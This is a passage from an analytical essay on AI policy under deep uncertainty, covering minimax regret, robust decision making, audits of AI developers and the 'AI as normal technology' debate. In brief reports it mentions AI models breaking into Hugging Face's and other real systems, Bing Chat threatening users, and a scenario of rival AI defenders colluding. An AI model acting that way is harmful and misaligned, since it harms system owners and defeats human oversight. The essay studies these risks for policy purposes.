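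The most direct test came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. By December, it had released a version of Astra to the public.

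A company did halt some work when it came near a threshold, but it was also dealing with an embarrassing break-in, so the pause is weak evidence that the threshold alone would have stopped it. The company also rewrote its rules at that moment, which is ambiguous. Rules from 2023 were bound to need revision, but a company that can revise its rules whenever they become burdensome hasn't committed to much.

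The choice between acting and waiting depends heavily on how reliable such promises are. In the two-state model, acting first is worth 42.5 if somebody is sure to reverse a mistake and 20 if nobody will. Waiting is worth 40, so acting first is better only if the chance of reversal is at least 89%. A government that lets development continue because companies have promised to stop in time is relying on the chance that they will, and the record since 2023 doesn't support a figure as high as 89%.

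A regulator may also abandon its own rules. *Technology Speed Limits* proves that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, a cap on growth that changes with the evidence is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace later. A regulator has less excuse to rewrite a rule when new facts arrive if the rule already sets out how to respond to them.

Some of these promises now overlap with law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

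### How much evidence should come before regulation?

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get.

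They argue in part that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could cause the company to lose a lawsuit. A good safety record can also be misleading about the risk of a new kind of disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A craft that fails once in 25 flights has a 69% chance of surviving nine, so those successes were weak evidence that it was safe enough.

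Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly, because process regulation produces information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of large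 models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States one.

A government has little to gain by waiting to adopt a reporting rule, because the rule is fairly easy to repeal and the question may never be answered without it. But Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the downside of registration "practically negligible". They don't estimate what registration costs, and a start-up may find the paperwork harder than Google does.

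By 2025 the two camps had moved closer. Bommasani and a larger group, this time listing their company ties, acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also favoured if-then rules, because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still work together on how to respond.

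They still disagree about how much proof a costly or restrictive rule needs. In the two-state model, no single standard is right for every case, because the standard depends on how much is lost by waiting. If waiting a year loses nothing, a government should wait until it is certain. If waiting loses 20 of the 100, the government should act once the probability passes 0.75. If the harm would arrive within the year, waiting loses the whole 100, so the threshold falls back to 0.375 and a government that waits for strong evidence will act too late.

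## How can one choose when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

All the thresholds so far, for acting, waiting or paying for research, need a value of *p*, the probability of the favourable answer. On AI, people often can't agree on one, and may not even agree on how a policy produces its effects. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this *deep uncertainty*, when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model best relates actions to consequences. Some writers also include disagreement about how to value the results.

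Policy analysts traditionally predict the future and then recommend the best action for that prediction. Lempert and colleagues argue that under deep uncertainty this leads to gridlock, because people argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or to overconfidence, where people choose a policy that fails if the forecast is wrong.

### Testing a plan against many futures

*Robust decision making* (RDM), a method from the American research organisation RAND, starts with a plan and uses a computer to find the futures in which the plan fails. A *robust* plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

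The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California, began using the method in 2007. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but did not account for climate change.

The people involved first frame the decision by agreeing on their goals, the available actions, the main uncertainties and what counts as failure. For the water agency, the plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

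Analysts then test the plan against many possible futures. RAND used a model to combine different assumptions about the climate, the local economy and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. In a representative sample of 200 cases, the plan failed in about 120.

The next step is to find out what the failures have in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. The plan failed if rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Managers who disagreed about how likely this combination was could still agree that it was the plan's weak point.

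They could then compare remedies. Adding every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been the hardest plan to carry out. So RAND also tested adaptive plans, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap passed a set threshold. Making the 2005 plan adaptive, with the same initial investments, reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and more water stored for dry years, and this plan failed in 25 cases.

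Analysts repeat the cycle with the improved plan and look for futures that would overturn their conclusion. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, demonstrates the method on carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. That analysis sampled 1,611 futures from a much larger set, so its last step was to search the rest for counterexamples.

The water study changed a real plan, and Lempert and colleagues report that it helped win over ratepayers who doubted climate change. But the fall from 120 failures to 25 was simulated, on the assumption that the agency would keep checking and act on what it found. Judging by the AI companies' record with their own triggers, this assumption can be the weakest part of an adaptive plan.

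### An insurance policy whose sign depended on Congress

RAND also applied the method to a dispute over whether a policy would help or harm. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress promised to share the cost of very large attacks with insurers that offered this coverage. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, nobody knew whether it would save or cost taxpayers money.

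The analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that the sign of the effect depended mainly on two. One was the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 2001. The other was how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners.

The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Almost any other assumption would have led them to the opposite conclusion. RAND showed how much Congress would have to pay these owners for the law to save money, so it did not have to predict what Congress would do. Congress renewed the law. A switching probability is a threshold like RAND's, but for how likely the good answer has to be.

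### Adding a limited pilot

In the two-state model so far, the government can either do nothing or adopt the measure fully, which is worth +100 if the answer is yes and −60 if it is no. Suppose it can also run a limited pilot, worth +50 if the answer is yes and −10 if it is no. The pilot's expected value is 60*p* − 10, compared with 160*p* − 60 for full adoption.

| Probability of yes | Highest expected value |
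|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Do nothing |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | Pilot |
| Above 1/2 | Full adoption |

A compromise such as the pilot can end one disagreement and start another. The two advisers who put *p* at 0.35 and 0.40 disagreed about full adoption, but both would now choose the pilot. The advisers at 0.45 and 0.95 both favored full adoption, but the one at 0.45 would now prefer the pilot.

If nobody can agree on *p* at all, the government can compare *regret*, the gap between a choice's result and the best result possible given the true answer. The pilot's regret is 50 if the answer is yes, when full adoption is best, and 10 if the answer is no, when doing nothing is best.

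| | Regret if yes | Regret if no | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pilot | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the pilot.

Another cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the option whose worst result is least bad. With these numbers it picks doing nothing, but only because the table counts inaction as zero in both states. If a yes means that the world faces a danger that would do 200 units of harm without the policy, and the table counts that harm, the worst results become −200 for doing nothing, −150 for the pilot and −100 for full adoption, so maximin picks full adoption. The regrets stay the same, because counting the harm lowers every option's result in the yes state by 200.

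Minimax regret can be too cautious when people's estimates of *p* all fall within a limited range. If every adviser puts *p* between 0.3 and 0.6, the pilot's expected value is never more than 10 below that of the best option. Full adoption can be 20 below and doing nothing 36 below, so the pilot is still a good compromise. But if every adviser puts *p* above 0.6, they should all prefer full adoption, while minimax regret would still pick the pilot because it ignores probabilities.

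Minimax regret does not always favour the mildest measure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 possible states of the world and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for uncertainty about the models led to faster emissions cuts. If doing too little has much worse consequences than doing too much, minimax regret favours doing more.

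### Applying a policy to some cases

Sometimes a government can apply a policy to only some of the people or companies it might cover. The economist Charles Manski has used minimax regret to choose how many. Suppose there is no pilot, and the government applies the full policy to a fraction *f* of cases, with gains and losses in proportion. Its regret is 100(1 − *f*) if the answer is yes and 60*f* if it is no. Raising *f* reduces one and increases the other, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

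100(1 − *f*) = 60*f*, so *f* = 100/160 = 62.5%

The maximum regret is then 37.5, compared with 60 for full adoption and 100 for doing nothing. In general, the best fraction is gain/(gain + loss), or 1 minus the switching probability. In this model, 37.5 is also the most that perfect information could be worth, because its value is the expected regret of the best choice made without it.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for cases where the data give only upper and lower limits on a policy's effect. If both limits are positive, the policy should apply to everyone, and if both are negative, to nobody. If one is positive and the other negative, it should apply to some people and not others. A government that has to treat everyone alike should adopt the policy if the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss, as it does with limits of +100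 and −60.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) suggests thinking of maximum regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. A government that applies the policy to 62.5% of cases would then owe at most 37.5, without knowing in advance whether it would owe this to people it harmed or to people it failed to help.

If the pilot is available too, the government can reduce its maximum regret further, to 30, by adopting the policy fully in 40% of cases and running the pilot in the other 60%. The total result would then be +70 or −30.

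The calculation works only if a partial policy has a proportional effect. A government could license a share of the chips that foreign companies want to buy, provided the buyers don't pass them on. But a developer that gives a model's weights to 62.5% of applicants has in practice published them, because one careless or malicious recipient can copy them for everybody else. Partial policies can also be unfair, since similar companies may face different rules. However, the government can compare the companies under each set of rules and may learn whether the policy works.

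### Do the results depend on which futures analysts include?

A small stress test can use the earlier invented example of chip controls, which cut a country's computing supply at first but make it grow faster. The table shows how much the controls change that supply in the year the most important AI systems arrive.

| Yearly growth under the controls | AI arrives in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
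| 30% | −70% | −55% | −34% |
| 40% | −57% | −7% | +102% |
| 50% | −39% | +86% | +468% |

The controls backfire in three of the nine futures. They would backfire in one of six if the analyst left out year 15, and in five of twelve if the analyst added year 20. An analyst can therefore make a policy look safe or dangerous by choosing which years to include.

The boundary between success and failure doesn't move, though. The controls backfire if AI arrives after about year 7 with 50% growth, about year 10 with 40%, or about year 20 with 30%. The best reply to the objection is to use the results to show when a policy fails, not to count the failures. The online post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* accepts that the choice of futures can be arbitrary, but points to research on how to find the relevant ones and says that some judgement is unavoidable.

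No map can include a factor nobody thought of. The two government agencies would have stayed wrong about the direction of the insurance law's effect if nobody had asked what a future Congress would do. RDM's search for counterexamples helps only with factors already in the model.

### Can an option that nobody wants change the choice?

Suppose someone proposes a crash programme worth +130 if the answer is yes and −200 if it is no. It fails under minimax regret because its maximum regret is 200. But including it as an option raises the best possible result in the yes state from 100 to 130, which adds 30 to every other option's regret in that state.

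| | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 60 | 60 |
| Pilot | 50 | 80 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 130 |

The rule now picks full adoption instead of the pilot, although nobody has learned anything new about either. A lobbyist who wanted full adoption could get it by proposing a reckless alternative.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) regard this as a reason to stop measuring success by regret. They examine *robust satisficing*, a rule associated with RDM that selects the option that is good enough over the widest range of futures or probabilities. RDM studies usually define "good enough" as having low regret. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, such as a minimum income per person, because new options can't change whether an old one meets it. They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse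 effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but no choice would then have caused any regret.

"Good enough" can be a better test than "best". Suppose one picks the option that has the highest expected value over the largest share of probabilities from 0 to 1. Full adoption wins with half of the range, ahead of the pilot with a third. If a slightly more ambitious version of full adoption is added, worth +101 or −63, the two versions get about a quarter each and the pilot wins, much as two similar candidates can split the vote and let a rival win an election.

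Robust satisficing avoids this because both versions can count as good enough at the same probability. If an expected value of at least 10 is good enough, the pilot meets that standard at 67% of the probabilities in the range, and full adoption meets it at 56%. Adding the more ambitious version doesn't change either figure.

But somebody still has to choose the standard. Raising the minimum from 10 to 30 reverses the choice, because full adoption then meets it over 44% of the range and the pilot over only 33%. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how low regret has to be, and they presume that decision-makers set their own limit. Robust satisficing could also permit an option that is good enough but worse than another in every future. This problem is easier to solve, because one can add a rule that rejects any such option.

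### Does robustness rely on hidden probabilities?

A more basic objection is that measuring how many futures a plan succeeds in amounts to assigning probabilities. Saying that full adoption is best over half of the range from 0 to 1 gives equal weight to equal parts of that range. Anyone who does this is in effect using the average, *p* = 0.5, and might as well calculate expected values. At 0.5, full adoption and the pilot are both worth 20.

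Equal weights are also less neutral than they seem, because the probabilities they imply depend on how analysts choose to space the futures. In the chip example, suppose the controls raise the growth of supply to between 32% and 50% a year. Supply would then take 17 years at the lowest rate, and 7 years at the highest, to catch up with what it would have been without the controls. It catches up by year 10 in about half of the futures if analysts space them evenly by growth rate, but in only 29% if they space them evenly by the date of catching up.

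Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the evidence may be too poor to support any single probability. In that case, the right response is to hold a set of probabilities, none of which is the "true" one, and the share of the set that favours a policy is not the probability that the policy is right. They are unsure how convincing this reply is. Writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a true one exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

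The objection is strong against reading the water study's 120 failures in 200 cases as a 60% chance of failure. It is much weaker against the finding that the plan fails when three conditions occur together, which involves no counting. But the agency can't work out from the map alone how much to spend on protecting itself against those conditions. Somebody has to judge how seriously to take them, even if they never write down a probability.

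There is also little evidence on whether robust decision making (RDM) leads to better results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is young and is meant for decisions with very long-term effects, so it has no suitable track record. They therefore think the case for it has to rest on whether its reasoning is sound.

### What has been done for AI

Most of the work on AI consists of proposals. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty could repair "fractured conversations" between experts, officials and the public in a period of rapid change. The argument concerns policy analysis in general, and Lempert does not test any AI policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures meant to avoid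 disaster whatever course AI takes, but they do not use a model to test them.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making (RDM). Governments would write a broad set of AI crisis scenarios and list what they would need in each, such as staff, equipment or legal powers. Everything on the list would cost far more than any realistic budget, so they would favour capabilities that are useful in many scenarios or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. They would repeat the exercise whenever events passed signposts agreed in advance. The paper argues that governments without such a process may simply react to whichever risk is getting attention.

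Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good, have proposed computer models in which governments, companies and the public respond to one another, so that think tanks could test AI policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. Their posts describe how such a model might work but don't report results from one.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) reports the closest published result, though it uses a different method. It starts with scenarios of AI harm that members of the public wrote and rated. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far, then searches for sets of policies that reduce perceived harm at an acceptable cost and with public support. The algorithm selects only a few cheap, highly rated policies when these aims have equal weight, but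 many more when reducing harm has priority.

The simulation shows how much the recommended policies depend on what one values. It does not show whether those policies would work, because it relies on people's impressions of harm. It also varies the importance of each aim, whereas an RDM study would vary the facts about AI that could make a policy help or harm.

No one appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI policy. Chip controls would be a reasonable place to start, since analysts have estimates of Chinese chip production, smuggling and the demand for computing power. How a rival government would react, or whether an AI system would escape control, would be much harder to model. Running a model thousands of times can show which assumptions matter most, but someone must first specify how each would affect the result.

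## Which AI measures are good whichever answer is right?

People who disagree about the facts, and even about how likely each answer is, can still agree on a measure that helps whichever answer is right. A *no-regret measure* is one that people expect to help, or at least not to harm, under every answer they take seriously. Such measures would be especially useful in the dispute over whether AI is an ordinary technology, because so many policies would help under one answer and harm under the other.

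Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is an ordinary technology. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. Their opponents expect AI systems to take over the work of building better AI, perhaps within a few years, and then to become far more capable than any human.

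Some positions fall between the two views. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the second view combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go, so a person can accept the claims about direction and doubt the rest. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who mixes the two views may end up contradicting themselves.

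### Containing AI or spreading it

*Nonproliferation* means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences to build models, or a ban on open weights. If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, these limits make sense because a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limits do harm if AI is a normal technology. The limits concentrate the market in a few companies, whose staff are then the only people able to study the best models closely. A flaw in one model also exposes every product that relies on it, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Spreading AI widely weakens monopolies and equips more defenders, but it could release a superintelligence that nobody can contain.

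Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can escape this dilemma by compromising. Invented numbers show how a compromise could fail. Suppose strict limits are worth +100 if superintelligence is coming and −60 if it is not. Looser limits might let so many models leak that they are worth only +10 if superintelligence is coming, but still concentrate the market enough to be worth −40 if it is not. The looser limits then have a positive expected value only if the probability of superintelligence is above 0.8, when strict limits are far better. The limited pilot in the last section was a good compromise because it kept half the benefit and only a sixth of the harm.

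Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual method of estimating probabilities and choosing the policy with the highest expected value. An insurer can price car insurance from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There are no similar past events or precise models for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and nobody knows how to put a number on a breach of that principle.

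*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply from the other side, comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that the risk of nuclear war is also uncertain, yet governments still have to prepare for it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The paper compares dismissing uncertain AI risks to dismissing a pandemic as too speculative to worry about, as some people did in the early weeks of COVID-19.

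### Four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience* instead of probabilities. Resilience is a society's capacity to deal with harm, and it includes preparing to limit the damage from accidents and attacks that nobody can predict. They sort the possible measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | In any future |
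| Building capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | In any future |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to use AI | In any future |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open model releases, wide access for defenders, several regulators instead of one | If AI is a normal technology |

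They hope both sides will accept the first three groups. They recommend that governments also pursue the fourth "cautiously", while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

That last recommendation is hard to defend without probabilities. Suppose wider access does 10 units of good if AI is normal and 1,000 units of harm if it is not. Wider access is then worth pursuing only if the chance that AI is not normal is below about 1%. A government also couldn't fully reverse an open release.

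The AI Futures Project thinks the dilemma is partly false. It expects large companies to build dangerous systems first, and it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving those companies alone. A treaty under which the United States and China both slowed AI development could reduce both the risk of losing control and the concentration of power. The group also doubts that spreading AI makes society more resilient. It argues that after a terrorist attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

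A slowdown would still do harm if AI is normal, since it would delay useful products to prevent a disaster that would not have happened. The treaty may therefore avoid the dispute about open models without being a no-regret measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty itself. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI disastrously pursuing aims its makers did not intend) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might reveal whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled whether it would. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor propose more research on how criminals actually use it, monitoring of its uses and failures, and official guidance on what evidence would affect decisions. When weighing a policy, they would also count its effect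 on the supply of evidence, such as the research that open models make possible.

### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The other writers were Narayanan, Kapoor, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

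Besides disclosure and independent audits, all six supported stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside safety researchers. They wanted governments to build enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also thought it would be dangerous for a company to secretly use AI to improve its AI very quickly, and wanted governments to watch for this.

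The six took no position on open weights, chip exports, licences or a slowdown, where there is most dispute over whether a measure helps or harms. They also did not say what a government should do if it discovered secret rapid progress. The discovery would be of little use if the government had no power to intervene, or if officials could not agree on how to use that power.

### How could an audit do harm?

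In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without an outside check, the public would have had only the more confident version.

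But a thorough public audit could also help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, publishing everything could have intensified the race. With the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is unlikely to persuade sceptics such as Salvaggio, whose *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws attention to the missing evidence. Showing the redacted evidence to government experts could avoid part of this problem, if the government had enough of them.

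People may also trust an audit too much. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of harm unless the government takes precautions, which themselves do 5 units of harm. Without an audit, the government should take them. If an audit catches only a quarter of dangerous systems, there is still a 7.5% chance that the system is dangerous and passes. If the government drops its precautions after every pass, the expected harm rises from 5 units to about 7.6. A government that understands how weak the audit is will keep the precautions and be no worse off than it was without the audit.

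Critics think current audits are weak in several ways. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic, and that an accountant with such close social ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Better rules on independence would not fix a more basic problem that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control.

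Audits also cost money. If one cost $2 million, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Requiring audits of every developer would push out small competitors and concentrate the market, which is also what Narayanan and Kapoor fear from nonproliferation. The common-ground writers ask for audits of frontier developers only, which avoids most of this harm.

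The tests can go wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems because of a mistake in a test that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case while assembling records for METR, so outside scrutiny helped reveal the problem.

Finally, even if a transparency rule is good whichever answer is right, a law containing it may not be, because the law can also include bad measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

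Audits of the largest developers seem beneficial whichever view of AI is right, provided that officials don't respond to them by relaxing other precautions. That condition is hard to meet, because companies will cite a favorable audit as a reason for fewer restrictions.

### How could helping defenders do harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor also list incentives for defenders to use AI among the measures that help in any future. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and they became important tools for defence even though anyone could download them. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two call for similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which are poorly protected.

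This measure can backfire if the defenders' AI is misaligned. The AI Futures Project points out that if both the attacker's and the defender's systems are misaligned, there is no defence. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

The risk depends on how much control the defenders hand over. The payoffs below are invented.

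| | The AI is trustworthy | The AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports flaws and people repair them | +30 | +10 |
| AI runs the defences itself | +50 | −200 |

Only the first version is a no-regret measure. If the AI is trustworthy, this version provides 20 fewer units of benefit than letting the AI run the defences, but letting the AI run them is the better choice only if the chance that it is trustworthy exceeds about 91%. The common-ground rule against letting AI control critical systems is another reason to choose the first version. But the first version's benefit would shrink if people repair flaws too slowly to stop attackers who use AI at full speed.

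### Are the agreed measures strong enough?

A measure can be good under both answers and still be much too weak under one of them. Suppose the agreed measures do 5 units of good if AI is normal, and prevent 20 of the 1,000 units of harm a disaster would do if AI could escape control. Adding strict limits on AI development would do 60 units of harm in the first case and prevent another 500 in the second. The limits are worth adding if the chance of the second case is above 60/560, or about 11%, so people who put that chance at 1% and 25% would still disagree about them. If AI could in fact escape control, stopping at the agreed measures has a regret of 500.

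The AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" because so many of their recommendations overlap with its own. But it thinks monitoring and similar controls will work only while AI is close to human ability. It argues that a strong password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined national intelligence agency, and that the only real protection against a superintelligence would be to make sure it didn't want to harm anyone.

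The agreed measures could still help a government discover that it needs stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that if governments can't manage the relatively easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones. They wrote that by May 2026 the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, even though both camps supported them.

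They wrote this in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, since growth is average and unemployment is below 5%. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do, and that governments must therefore adopt "extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market.

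Kapoor and Narayanan reply that extraordinary measures tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies that did not cause it, or bypass the normal process of making laws. The United States restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Nuclear nonproliferation has been more successful, but it took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it depended on uranium being hard to enrich. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and that restrictions delay wide access to dangerous abilities by only a few months.

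They conclude that governments should spend those months on resilience, and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The two sides are not very far apart on misuse, since a temporary limit and a programme of repairs work better together. But the argument about delay does not address the fear of losing control. If the danger comes from the first superintelligence, inside the company that builds it, then it doesn't depend on how soon others can copy the system.

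Narayanan and Kapoor base their policies on the premise that AI is normal technology. The online essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that those policies may be right because AI is abnormal, since slowing down would weaken defenders while their adversaries speed up.

### What the events of 2026 add

The common-ground writers jointly predicted that until AI could do virtually everything top human experts can, it would remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. They expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress during that time, but not dramatically, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029. AI systems have already solved long-open problems in mathematics, so the last prediction was too cautious, at least in that field.

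The prediction about AI working alone also looks doubtful. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* that there was "mounting evidence" of AI agents working almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks.

The evidence on research speed is harder to judge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The common-ground writers never said how large an acceleration would count as dramatic, so both camps can claim that a doubling fits their view.

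In September 2026, Narayanan still expected a human bottleneck. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, and it is unclear how much better their products have become. But in a talk that July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the claim that AI is normal holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI improving itself without human help.

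In September Narayanan went further and called this closed loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. A rule that kept people involved in AI research could therefore be a stronger measure that both camps accept. If Narayanan is right that people will remain necessary anyway, the rule would be only a small burden. If the AI Futures Project is right, it would block the most dangerous step, at least in the countries that enforced it. Regulators would have to define how much human involvement is enough, because a researcher who approves changes without understanding them has no real control over them.

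## How have funders acted when they could not tell help from harm?

Foundations that fund the research and advocacy behind laws also have to judge which measures would help. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began making grants on the risks of AI in 2015. By 2020 it was unsure whether achieving many of the goals in AI governance would help or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics more cooperative by making everyone richer, or leave too little time to make AI safe.

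### What a small chance of harm does to a grant

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance, compared two imaginary grants of $1 million in Open Philanthropy's 2020 account.

| | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
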